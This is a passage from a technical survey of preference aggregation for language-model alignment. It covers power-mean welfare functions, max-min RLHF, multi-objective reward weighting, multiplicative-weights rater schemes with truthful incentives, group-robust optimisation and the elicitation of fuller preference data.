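In the nine-person example, A has a higher total than B under both methods. Suppose the developer then samples a second wording of C, which everyone values exactly as much as C. With range normalisation, the totals stay the same and A still beats B by 5 to 4.5. With standardised scores, B now beats A by 3.58 to 2.96.

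The copy lies in the middle of the four people's scale, so it reduces their standard deviation more than the other five's. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation gives the four people's preferences more weight. Range normalisation depends on the extremes instead, so if the developer added an answer that the four people valued at −1, rescaling would halve the differences between their values for the other answers.

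Scores from a reward model need even more care because the preference data don't determine their zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in score, so adding 5 to every answer's score leaves all its predictions unchanged. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set a zero point by assuming that the answers of a chosen baseline model have a constant average score. A developer who does this chooses to measure how well off people are relative to that baseline.

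Fitting also sets the unit of the scores, which depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose two groups care equally about their answers, but one has a rationality coefficient of 5 and the other a coefficient of 1. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each group, the first group's scores will be five times as spread out, so adding the two groups' scores will give the first group five times the influence. This happens whether or not anyone intended consistency to count.

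*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparing people with a similar unit, the economist Francis Edgeworth's "just perceivable increment of happiness", which is the smallest improvement a person can notice. Someone who can notice twice as many steps between her worst and best answers then counts twice as much, which not everyone will accept as fair.

### Voting rules for a chosen exponent

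A developer who has only rankings can still aim for a particular $p$ if she guesses how values are distributed. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) shows that, in a large electorate, the best rule for any finite $p$ gives points for each place in a ranking, as Borda's does. The points for place $k$ are the expected value of $(U_{(k)}^{\,p} - 1)/p$, or of $\log U_{(k)}$ when $p = 0$, where $U_{(k)}$ is how much a person values her $k$th choice.

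If people's values for three answers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their first, second and third choices are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. These averages are equally spaced, so the best scoring rule for $p = 1$ is Borda's count. For $p = 0$, second place gets two thirds as many points as first. If only the worst-off person's welfare counts, the best scoring rule is veto, which gives the same points to every place except the last.

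The proof assumes that people's values are independent draws from one distribution that favours no answer in advance. That assumption rules out camps such as the five and the four, which are the reason for worrying about $p$.

### The argument from gambles

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for averaging users' values, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose each user judges gambles by their expected value to her, and the group judges them by the expected value of some number. Suppose also that the group treats users symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every user is. Then the group must rank options by the sum, or equivalently the average, of the users' values.

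To see what this excludes, compare giving two people 1 each with tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 2 and which gets nothing. Each person expects 1 either way and is indifferent. A developer who cares only about the worst-off person can apply that concern in two ways:

- If she applies it to each outcome, the coin toss scores 0 and the equal split scores 1. She prefers the split although nobody affected does.
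- If she applies it to what each person can expect, the two options tie. But each result of the toss scores 0 by itself, so she values the gamble more than either of its prizes.

Each approach breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions. Someone who thinks tossing a coin is fairer than simply choosing a winner has a reason to reject the condition that the second approach breaks. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't put different people's values on a common scale.

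The difference matters in practice for a language model because it can vary its answers. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends applying the welfare function to each outcome when a single run matters most, and to expected totals when a system runs many times and its benefits accumulate. In the nine-person example, the best single answer for the worst-off person is B, which five people value at 0.1. If the model instead answers A 47 per cent of the time and B 53 per cent of the time, everyone gets an expected value of 0.53.

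### Max-min RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the second approach to language models, with groups of raters in place of individuals. They find the groups from the raters' choices:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes her recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by its raters.
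4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.

They then look for the language model

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\,\min_g\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At each step, they find the group with the lowest average reward and train the model to raise it.

This objective doesn't depend on group size. A minority of one in five counts as much as the majority, and so would a minority of one in a thousand. Within each group, the reward model still averages people's wishes. The method also compares reward levels between separately fitted models, so each model's arbitrary zero point can affect the result. For example, adding 3 to all of one group's scores could stop it from being the worst-off group.

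In a first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and one fifth preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. A review can satisfy both preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only at the other's expense.

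A second experiment used a model with seven billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. After four rounds, the procedure had put every rater in the right group. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted only 42 per cent of the smaller group's choices, compared with 70 per cent when the groups were the same size. The table gives the trained models' win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, for one of three pairs of groups.

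| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group 10 times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of raters for the max-min model, so the fairest comparison is with the baseline in the first row. The max-min model's lead over that baseline ranged from under one point to eight across the three pairs. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by seven points. The evidence that a single reward model neglects a small group is therefore stronger than the evidence that max-min training helps that group.

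### Several objectives and several groups

The same choice of $p$ arises when one person has several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other has an average of 0.5, which is higher than that of an answer that scores 0.4 on both. At $p = 0.5$, the second answer has the higher welfare, 0.40 compared with 0.25.

Nearly all earlier methods use a weighted sum, partly because it takes little compute. Once a developer has trained a separate model for each objective, she can get the best model for the weighted sum without further training by multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. This shortcut does not work for any other value of $p$.

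Xiong and Singh avoid the problem by solving a series of weighted sums. Their target set contains every combination of scores with a power mean of at least $c$. They measure the current model's average score on each objective, find the nearest point in the target set, and use the direction towards it as the next set of weights. An objective that falls short of the target therefore gets more weight.

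The method also works when groups disagree about the weights or $p$. One group might refuse to trade safety for helpfulness while another cares only about the average. The developer can aim for the scores that satisfy every group's target, and get as close as possible if no model reaches them. Or she can minimise a weighted mean of the groups' squared distances from their targets, which again requires an exponent. Xiong and Singh propose learning a group's weights by asking its members which objective shows the greatest difference between two answers.

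In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, they set $p$ at 0.5 and measured how far each method's scores were from the target. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method missed by 0.015 and the better of two weighted-sum methods by 0.078. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the distances were 0.229 and 0.808. Training directly on the power mean did worse than their method at every weighting, perhaps because they had to replace negative scores with zero, which leaves training with no signal to improve them. The weighted-sum methods optimize a different objective, so it isn't surprising that they miss this target. All the scores came from reward models, and they didn't ask people whether the answers were better balanced.

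These methods still need someone to choose $p$. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a way to postpone that choice. A developer builds a small portfolio of models such that, for each $p$ in a wide range, at least one model is close to the best. If the model must always give the same answer, the portfolio for the nine-person example needs only A and B. The decision-makers then choose between two concrete results instead of between values of $p$, though they still have to decide which group to disappoint.

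### Inferring the function from past decisions

Someone who can't say what $p$ should be may have revealed it in earlier decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing a school helped medically vulnerable people and hurt pupils and parents, so each decision is some evidence of how the officials weighed one group against the other.

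The method requires the value of each past option to each person. It then learns $p$, and the weights if they are unknown, from either the decision-maker's numerical ratings of each option's overall welfare or her choices between pairs of options.

A few choices can narrow $p$ considerably. Suppose an official who weights people equally chose A over B in the nine-person example, which means her $p$ is above 0.70. If she would also rather give two people 1.2 each than give one of them 3 and the other nothing, then $2 \times 1.2^p > 3^p$, so her $p$ is below 0.76.

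Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of examples needed grows with the number of people, $d$.

| Data | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare numbers | does not grow with $d$ | $d\log d$ |
| Choices between two options | $\log d$ | $d\log d$ |

Most of the data is therefore needed to learn a weight for each person. If each recorded choice has a known probability $\rho$ of being wrong, the bounds on the number of choices needed grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 6.25 when $\rho = 0.3$.

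Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from an American charity that decides which organisations should receive donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members valued the options, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues used these values but simulated the decisions. They fixed the exponent $p$ and a random set of weights, generated noisy welfare numbers and choices, and checked whether their algorithm could recover $p$ and the weights. The algorithm tried a range of exponents and fitted the weights for each.

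With more data and less noise, the estimates approached the true settings. The algorithm recovered $p$ less reliably from choices when the true value was −1.62, possibly because changing a negative $p$ has little effect on the predictions. The experiment shows that the method can find a power mean when decisions are based on one, but not that the charity or any official decides this way.

One objection is that the method copies the ethics of whoever made the past decisions, and predicting those decisions accurately does not justify them. If the charity's staff had always spared the volunteers long drives, even when this left distant neighbourhoods worse off, the fitted weights would favour the volunteers, and a system that used them would continue the practice.

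Pardeshi and colleagues reply that the fitted function can help people understand biases and design better measures of fairness. Eighteen weights and an exponent are much easier to argue about than thousands of separate decisions. A recipient who sees that her weight is a third of a volunteer's can ask why, and the charity can change it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue similarly that, in machine learning generally, social choice theory gives auditors terms for describing how a trained system combines preferences.

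This reply is good for examining past decisions but weaker for imitating them. Pardeshi and colleagues concede that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, and argue that restricting the model to power means reduces the risk. But a power mean depends only on how much each person gains or loses. If the charity sent food to a distant shelter because it had promised to, the algorithm could fit that decision only by giving more weight to the people who benefited, and an auditor would mistake the promise for a preference for those people.

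## Revising the weights and the rule during learning

A company that wants to weight its raters by accuracy usually has little evidence of their accuracy at first. It might give each new rater ten questions with known answers. A rater who is right 60 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting nine or more right. If she gets nine, the log-odds rule gives her a weight of 2.20 instead of the 0.41 that her true accuracy warrants. If the company fixes its weights at the start, she keeps the wrong weight for as long as she works there.

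Fixed weights also go out of date. Raters improve or get bored, the questions change, and new users may want different things from the old ones. Both problems are reasons to revise the weights online.

A company can revise the aggregation function during learning by changing its weights or replacing the rule. For example, it might keep a weighted average but give one rater less weight, or combine the same signals by counting majority contests instead of places in a ranking. Most published guarantees are about weights.

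### Multiplicative weights and regret

A simple method starts everyone at a weight of 1 and cuts each rater's weight in proportion to her latest error. If rater $i$ has a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1 in the current round, the company replaces her weight with

$$w_i\,(1-\alpha\,\ell_i),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. This is a multiplicative weights update. One mistake does little harm, but mistakes compound. With a step size of 0.1, a rater who loses 0.5 in every round keeps 60 per cent of her weight after ten rounds and 0.6 per cent after a hundred.

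Online methods are usually judged by regret, which is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Here a fixed choice means following one rater throughout. Suppose there are $N$ raters and $T$ rounds. Let $L$ be the sum over all rounds of the raters' average loss under their current weights, and let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best rater.

In each round, the sum of everyone's weights shrinks by a factor of exactly one minus $\alpha$ times the weighted average loss. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$, the sum after $T$ rounds is at most $N e^{-\alpha L}$. It is also at least the best rater's own weight, which is at least $e^{-\alpha L^* - \alpha^2 T}$ when $\alpha$ is no more than a half. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

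$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \alpha T.$$

The right side is smallest when $\alpha = \sqrt{\ln N / T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Regret therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round falls towards zero. Going from 10 raters to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only about 1.7.

The proof doesn't assume that raters' errors are independent, that their accuracy stays constant, or that the company knows anything about them beforehand. But it guarantees only that the method will do nearly as well as the best single rater. If 25 independent raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority is right 85 per cent of the time, but a method with zero regret might be right only 60 per cent of the time. The update also tends to give one rater nearly all the weight eventually. For two raters whose independent errors have variances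 of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the multiplicative update moves towards 1 and 0.

### Paying raters in influence

Once raters know that today's report affects tomorrow's weight, they have a reason to game it. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and users who rate everything 0 or 10 to pull an average their way. Their mechanism runs in rounds, perhaps one a week:

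1. The current model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts. For each pair, every rater reports a probability that the first answer is the preferred one.
2. The company takes the weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it with DPO.
3. It releases the model, learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair they preferred, and revises the weights.

If there are $m$ pairs, $\hat p_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s report on pair $j$, and $p_j$ is 1 when customers preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, the new weight is

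$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (\hat p_{ij} - p_j)^2\right).$$

Suppose Maya and Tom each have a weight of 1 and judge the same pair of answers. Maya reports 0.8 and Tom reports 0.4, so the company trains on 0.6. Customers then prefer the first answer. Maya's loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and Tom's is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With a step size of 0.5, their new weights are 0.98 and 0.82. If they gave the same reports in the next round, the combined report would be 0.62. After ten rounds like this one, Maya would have about six times Tom's weight. If customers had preferred the second answer in the first round, Maya's weight would have dropped to 0.68 and Tom's to 0.92.

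To see why honesty pays, suppose a rater believes that customers will prefer the first answer with probability $q$, and reports $x$. Her expected loss is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She can't change the last term, and the other term is smallest when $x = q$. Her new weight decreases linearly with her loss, so an honest report also gives her the highest expected weight.

Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage raters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a company gave a report a weight of 1 if it was within 0.2 of the result (0 or 1), 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the result has a 0.6 probability of being 1 would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported 0.6, but 0.6 if she reported 0.8.

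Even Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, rewards exaggeration. A rater who believes 0.7 does best to report about 0.81 when the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, but only about 0.71 when it is 0.1. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, simulated 50 raters and found that Hedge's regret per round did not fall over time. This is surprising, because their formula sets the rate below 0.1 for runs longer than about 350 rounds, and the example above suggests that raters gain little by exaggerating at such rates.

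The proof that raters report honestly assumes that they want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants weight in order to change the model may also care about this week's result. Suppose Tom thinks customers will probably prefer the second answer but wants the model to write more like the first. By reporting 1 instead of 0.4, he raises the combined report from 0.6 to 0.9. With two raters and 100 rounds, the mechanism's recommended step size is about 0.08, so the lie reduces his expected weight in the next round by only about 3 per cent. Small steps keep regret low over a long run, but they also reduce the weight a rater loses by lying.

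### Accuracy as agreement with customers

Hao and Duan call $p_j$ the ground-truth preference, but in the 2024 version it comes from customers' experience. It is therefore another human judgment, which the model's answers may have influenced. The mechanism rewards raters for predicting that judgment, regardless of their own opinion of the answers.

Suppose customers split 60 to 40 on a type of question, and a randomly chosen customer decides each pair. Maya reports 0.6 every time. Tom reports 0 every time because he sincerely agrees with the 40 per cent. At a step size of 0.08, Tom has about a twentieth of Maya's weight after 100 rounds, even though he reported his own wishes accurately. This is reasonable if the company hired Tom to forecast what customers will choose, but if it hired him so that the model would reflect people like him, he gradually loses the influence he was hired to have.

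### How quickly the weights learn

Hao and Duan recommend a step size of $\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ and prove in the 2026 paper that regret is then at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Averaging reports equally can make regret grow in proportion to $T$, because the best rater never gains weight. Taking the median report has the same problem.

The bound is weak over the periods a company might care about. With five raters and 100 rounds, nearly two years of weekly updates, it allows a regret of 0.27 per round, which is more than the 0.25 per round a company would lose by ignoring every rater and always using 0.5. After 500 rounds the bound falls to 0.12. Actual performance can be much better than this worst case, so simulations are useful for estimating it.

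In the 2024 simulations, Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random. In the simulation with five raters, the more accurate ones ended up with more weight. With 100 raters, regret per round fell towards zero. The simulated comparisons were about summaries of Reddit posts, but no person judged those summaries, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how people would respond.

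The 2026 version replaces customers' opinions with facts that a company can check later. For example, a driver might report whether a road is congested, and road sensors later reveal the answer. In a simulation with five raters of very different accuracy, the best one had more than 90 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds. When the company could consult only one rater per round, chosen at random in proportion to weight, a modified update also had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. In that setting, the best rater had a nearly 80 per cent chance of being chosen after 2,500 rounds.

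Checks may be wrong too. If each check is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of everything else, a rater does best by shifting her report by up to $\epsilon$, and the bound on regret per round rises by $2\epsilon$. An error rate of one in ten therefore adds 0.2 to the bound, almost as much as the loss from always answering 0.5. The result doesn't cover checks that share a bias.

Hao and Duan also trained versions of GPT-2 to detect whether a radio channel was busy, using a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions. Over 20 rounds, the model trained with their mechanism had a higher win rate than those trained with the other methods they tried. They define win rate as the share of test questions that the trained model gets right and the original gets wrong, without subtracting questions that training made the model get wrong. The reports came from radio measurements, so the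 experiment can't show whether people would report honestly.

### When the best rater changes

The guarantee compares the method with the best fixed rater, so it offers little assurance when raters' accuracy changes during the run, which is one of the main reasons for revising weights. If Maya is more accurate for 200 rounds and Tom is then more accurate by the same margin, he needs about another 200 rounds to catch up. A company could give old rounds less influence, but the bound above would no longer apply.

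Newcomers raise a similar problem. Hao and Duan prove that a newcomer whose expected loss is lower by at least $\Delta$ overtakes an established rater within about

$$\frac{\ln(w_{\text{old}}/w_{\text{new}})}{\alpha\Delta}$$

rounds. They describe this as quick, because a large initial gap enters only through its logarithm. But suppose the established rater starts with ten times the weight and the newcomer's loss is lower by 0.1. With the step size recommended for five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is about 430 rounds.

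Starting the newcomer at 1 would create the opposite problem, because weights in this mechanism only fall. A rater with an average loss of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.07 after 500 rounds, so an untested newcomer would count for nearly 15 times as much. The company again has to choose starting weights for people whose accuracy it doesn't know.

### Raising the weight of groups the model serves badly

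Multiplicative updates can also increase weight where losses are high. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to protect groups that a model fits poorly. It looks for the model $\pi$ that minimises $\max_g L_g(\pi)$, where $L_g(\pi)$ is the model's DPO loss on the comparisons from group $g$.

The method treats training as a game in which one side adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss and the other adjusts the group weights $a_g$ to increase it. In simplified form, each round replaces $a_g$ with $a_g e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains the model with them. The published algorithm samples one comparison at a time and corrects for the size of its group. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9.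 With $\eta = 0.5$, their new weights are 0.44 and 0.56. The second group's weight keeps rising until the model fits both groups equally well.

Like max-min RLHF, the method of Ramesh and colleagues is meant to help the worst-off group, but it does not use a separate reward model for each group. It adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently instead of finding one compromise. On global opinion survey data, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the differences between groups.

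A group's loss can stay high even when the model isn't neglecting its wishes. If a group picks answers at random, its expected loss on new comparisons can't fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whatever the model learns. If the other group's loss has fallen to 0.2 and $\eta = 0.5$, the random group's relative weight grows more than elevenfold in ten rounds. The update that penalises inaccurate raters would wrongly reduce the weight of a group whose wishes are sincere but unusual. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two aims.

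### Changing the weights on several rewards

A developer may also revise the weights on the objectives during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. The models quickly learned to be brief, but with fixed weights, about a third of the training effort still went to brevity. Fixed weighted sums also can't reach some efficient compromises between the objectives.

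One of their two methods keeps the weights people specify but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is higher after the model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched or beat on every objective. This changes how strongly the reward affects training, but not the relative importance of the objectives.

The other method does revise the weights. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the gradient for objective $i$, meaning the direction in which changing the model most increases its score on that objective. Each step multiplies the objective's weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ and $\mu$ together set the step size and

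$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k.$$

The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An objective gains weight if the model still has much to learn about it, or if improving it also improves the others.

The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter model trained with one of three algorithms. Each row averages the best compromises that the model reached during training.

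| Weights | Correct | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring correctness | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Revised by gradient | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The weight on brevity fell from one third to about 0.2, yet the answers were shorter than with any fixed weights. With a second training algorithm, revising the weights improved all three results. With the third algorithm, it made the answers shorter and clearer, but the share of correct answers was one percentage point lower than with the best fixed weights.

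These gains came from objectives that a model could improve together. For two other models, shorter answers were less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report limited gains. They leave open how to decide which objective should take priority in such cases.

The formula would be a poor way to decide priorities, because it doesn't include how much people care about each objective. Suppose three objectives have gradients of length 1. Two point in the same direction, and the third, safety, points 120 degrees away from them. The values of $I_i$ are then 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so safety loses weight because it conflicts with the others. That may speed up learning, but it makes the developer's priorities depend on which objectives are compatible.

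*Adaptive Preference Arithmetic* (Nie, 2025) instead revises weights because one user's wishes change. The system estimates how strong each of the user's preferences is and combines the next-word predictions for each preference in those proportions. It scored over 18.9 and 14.2 per cent higher than a widely used agent framework at, respectively, recommending items in conversation and using websites for a particular person. Here the new weights are meant to reflect what the user wants now, so their accuracy depends on the estimates of preference strength.

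### Keeping the rule while the outcome changes

A voting rule can also take in new votes without changing its weights. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a procedure with an urn of balls, each labelled with one of the options. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option she prefers, and a ball for that option replaces the other one. With a small probability $r$, a ball changes to a random label, so no option disappears for good.

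In the nine-person example, suppose the urn starts with equal numbers of A, B and C balls. At first, B gains balls four times as fast as A on average, mostly at C's expense. As C disappears, A's narrow majority over B matters more, and A slowly takes over.

With enough balls and a small $r$, the shares of rounds that each option wins approach a maximal lottery. For these nine people, A wins almost every round. Nobody has to rank all the options or keep a table of votes. If voters arrive, leave or change their minds, the urn moves towards the maximal lottery for the new population. Until it gets there, the results partly reflect people who have left.

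*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) builds on the urn process for AI systems that face many kinds of request. Its method adapts the outcome to the user's context and keeps the good properties of a maximal lottery. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) applies the same approach to recommendations. In both the urn process and Heymann's method, feedback changes the outcome, but the developer has already chosen maximal lotteries as the rule.

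### Rules that emerge when models adjust to one another

Sometimes nobody chooses the aggregation rule, and it results from how separately trained models adjust to one another. For example, several hospitals might each train a model on their own patients' preferences. They can't share the data, but each can see the others' current models and keeps adjusting its own in response. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, worked out which aggregation function this process is equivalent to.

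In each round, a hospital looks for better answers while keeping its model close to a reference. It judges answers by comparing them with those of a challenger. The reference and the challenger can each stay fixed or be an average of the models the hospital watches, which gives four cases.

| | Fixed challenger | Challenger averaged from other models |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed reference** | Each hospital optimises alone | Hospitals affect one another but generally end with different models |
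| **Reference averaged from other models** | All choose the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards | The models' combined behaviour, averaged over time, is close to a maximal lottery |

In the bottom row, a hospital's weight is its influence divided by its temperature. Its influence is its long-run share of attention, which is high when influential hospitals watch its model closely. Its temperature is how strongly it penalises moving away from the reference, so a hospital with a stronger penalty gets less weight.

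Vojnović gives an example with three models whose influences are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 and whose temperatures are equal. The first model assigns a value of 6 to answer X and 0 to answer Y, while the other two assign 0 to X and 1 to Y. A third answer never wins. With a fixed challenger, X gets $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$, Y gets $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, and all three models converge on X.

When the challenger is also an average of the other models, only the chance of winning a comparison matters. The first model's data favour X almost every time, or about 0.5 above an even split, which contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The other two models' data favour Y 73 per cent of the time, which contributes $0.75 \times 0.23 = 0.17$. The second contribution is larger, so all three models now converge on Y, even though the preferences, influence and temperatures are unchanged.

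An engineer might replace a fixed evaluator with the current models to keep the comparison up to date, without realising that this changes the aggregation rule. With a fixed evaluator, a hospital can multiply its own weight by ten by multiplying its rewards, which nobody else can see, by ten. Comparisons prevent this, but they limit how much a strong preference can count. In either case, a central model that others track twice as closely as it tracks them has two thirds of the influence, however many followers it has.

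These dynamics are related to multiplicative weights. When both the reference and the challenger come from other models, the models' combined policy follows an exponential version of the update, so its average over time comes close to a maximal lottery even if the individual models never converge.

Vojnović tested the weighted-sum case with three copies of a small language model. Each learned to favour a different quality that people had rated in a public dataset of paired answers. The test used prompts for which weighted and unweighted sums of the ratings favoured different answers. After 25 rounds, the models together favoured the answer with the higher weighted sum on 94 per cent of these prompts when a low temperature gave one model its weight, and on 93 per cent when extra attention did. The models chose between two given answers, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have written.

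### Learning which rule to use

A developer could also replace the voting rule deliberately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a modular system in which a jury's preferences guide the model and the developer can choose both the jury and the voting rule. In preliminary tests with the PRISM data and simulated annotators from the past, both choices could change the results substantially, especially when jurors disagreed.

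Multiplicative weights can shift weight towards the rule that scores better, but the company has to choose the score. Suppose it treats Borda's rule and Copeland's as two raters and scores each one's choices. In the nine-person example, Borda's rule returns B and Copeland's returns A. If the company asks a random person which of the two answers she prefers, A wins five times in nine and Copeland's rule gains weight. If it counts how often people get their least favourite answer, A is the least favourite of four of the nine and B of none, so Borda's rule gains weight. The regret bound holds for both scores, so the company can't use it to choose between them.

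## Recording fuller preferences than a choice between two answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to lose weight before a wedding in two months. One answer suggests smaller meals and a daily walk. The other is much longer and sets out a plan for fasting every second day. Two raters, Ruth and Dan, both choose the first answer, Ruth because it is short and Dan because he thinks fasting could harm someone with an eating disorder.

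| Question | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | Walking | Walking |
| By how much? | Slightly | A lot |
| Which answers are acceptable? | Both | Only walking |
| When would you want the fasting plan? | Whenever the user asks for more detail | Only if a doctor is involved |
| Why did you choose as you did? | It is shorter | Fasting is dangerous for some people |

Developers usually record only the top row. Suppose the model could also give a short version of the fasting plan. Two raters like Ruth would welcome it and two like Dan would object, but each pair would be recorded as two votes for walking. An aggregation function would return the same output for these identical records, so it would be wrong about one of the pairs, whatever rule and weights the developer chose.

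More comparisons can supply some of the missing information. If Dan also rejects a short fasting plan and accepts a long walking plan, the developer can infer that he doesn't mind long plans. But, as with the grant information for students, comparisons alone can't always show how much people care.

A developer can instead ask raters for more than a choice between two answers. This takes more of their time, and the developer then needs a way to combine their responses.

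### Strength, ties and incomparable answers

To record how strong a preference is, a developer can offer choices such as "slightly better" and "much better", or ask for a score from 1 to 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when a reward model is trained to minimise squared error on these scores, its output approaches the average score across people, even if nobody recorded who gave which score.

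Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices does not guarantee this, as the nine-person example showed. But scores, like the values in a welfare function, must be on a common scale, and people can gain by exaggerating them.

A button for ties takes less work. The developer can count each tie as half a win for each answer. But a person may decline to choose because she finds neither option better, without considering them equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk poverty or move to a rich country without political freedom.

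Making a small improvement to one of two answers can show whether a person finds them exactly tied or can't compare them. If they are tied, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it the winner, but if the person can't compare them, they still won't have a preference after the correction. A single score per answer can represent a tie but not an inability to compare.

People can record gaps in their preferences by giving each answer a range of scores. One answer then counts as better only if its whole range is higher than the other's. If Ruth gives one answer 40 to 70 and another 50 to 60, the ranges overlap, so the developer records no preference. The developer can also keep separate scores for, say, safety and usefulness, and record a preference only when one answer is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Either method may leave several answers that no other answer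 beats, and the developer will then need another rule to choose among them. Raters may also report that answers are incomparable just to avoid a difficult decision.

### Sets of acceptable answers

Raters can also mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. The developer can then choose the answer that the most raters accept, which is approval voting, or keep every answer whose acceptance rate passes some threshold and let the model vary between them.

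The result depends on how much value an answer must have before people accept it. In the nine-person example, the four people who like B best give A no value, and the other five value B at 0.1. If those five accept only A, A wins by 5 votes to 4. If they decide that 0.1 is good enough and accept B too, B wins by 9 votes to 5.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments of this kind in Malaysia. Even the date of independence has two reasonable answers there, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. The study used topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts to generate prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, and kept 107 of them. Three language models answered each prompt. Three people from a group of 20 then judged each answer separately and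 explained their decisions.

| Answers that at least two of the three raters accepted | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 21 |
| Two or three | 85 |

On 79 per cent of the prompts, a rule that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would therefore discard at least one other answer that a majority of raters accepted. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted an answer giving practical advice about office life. The rule would discard another answer, about the tension between national identity and business habits, that two of them also accepted.

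The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it looks. The raters gave 963 judgments and accepted the answer in 625 of them, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On a stricter test, all three raters accepted the same two or more answers on 23 prompts, only slightly more than the about 20 expected at random.

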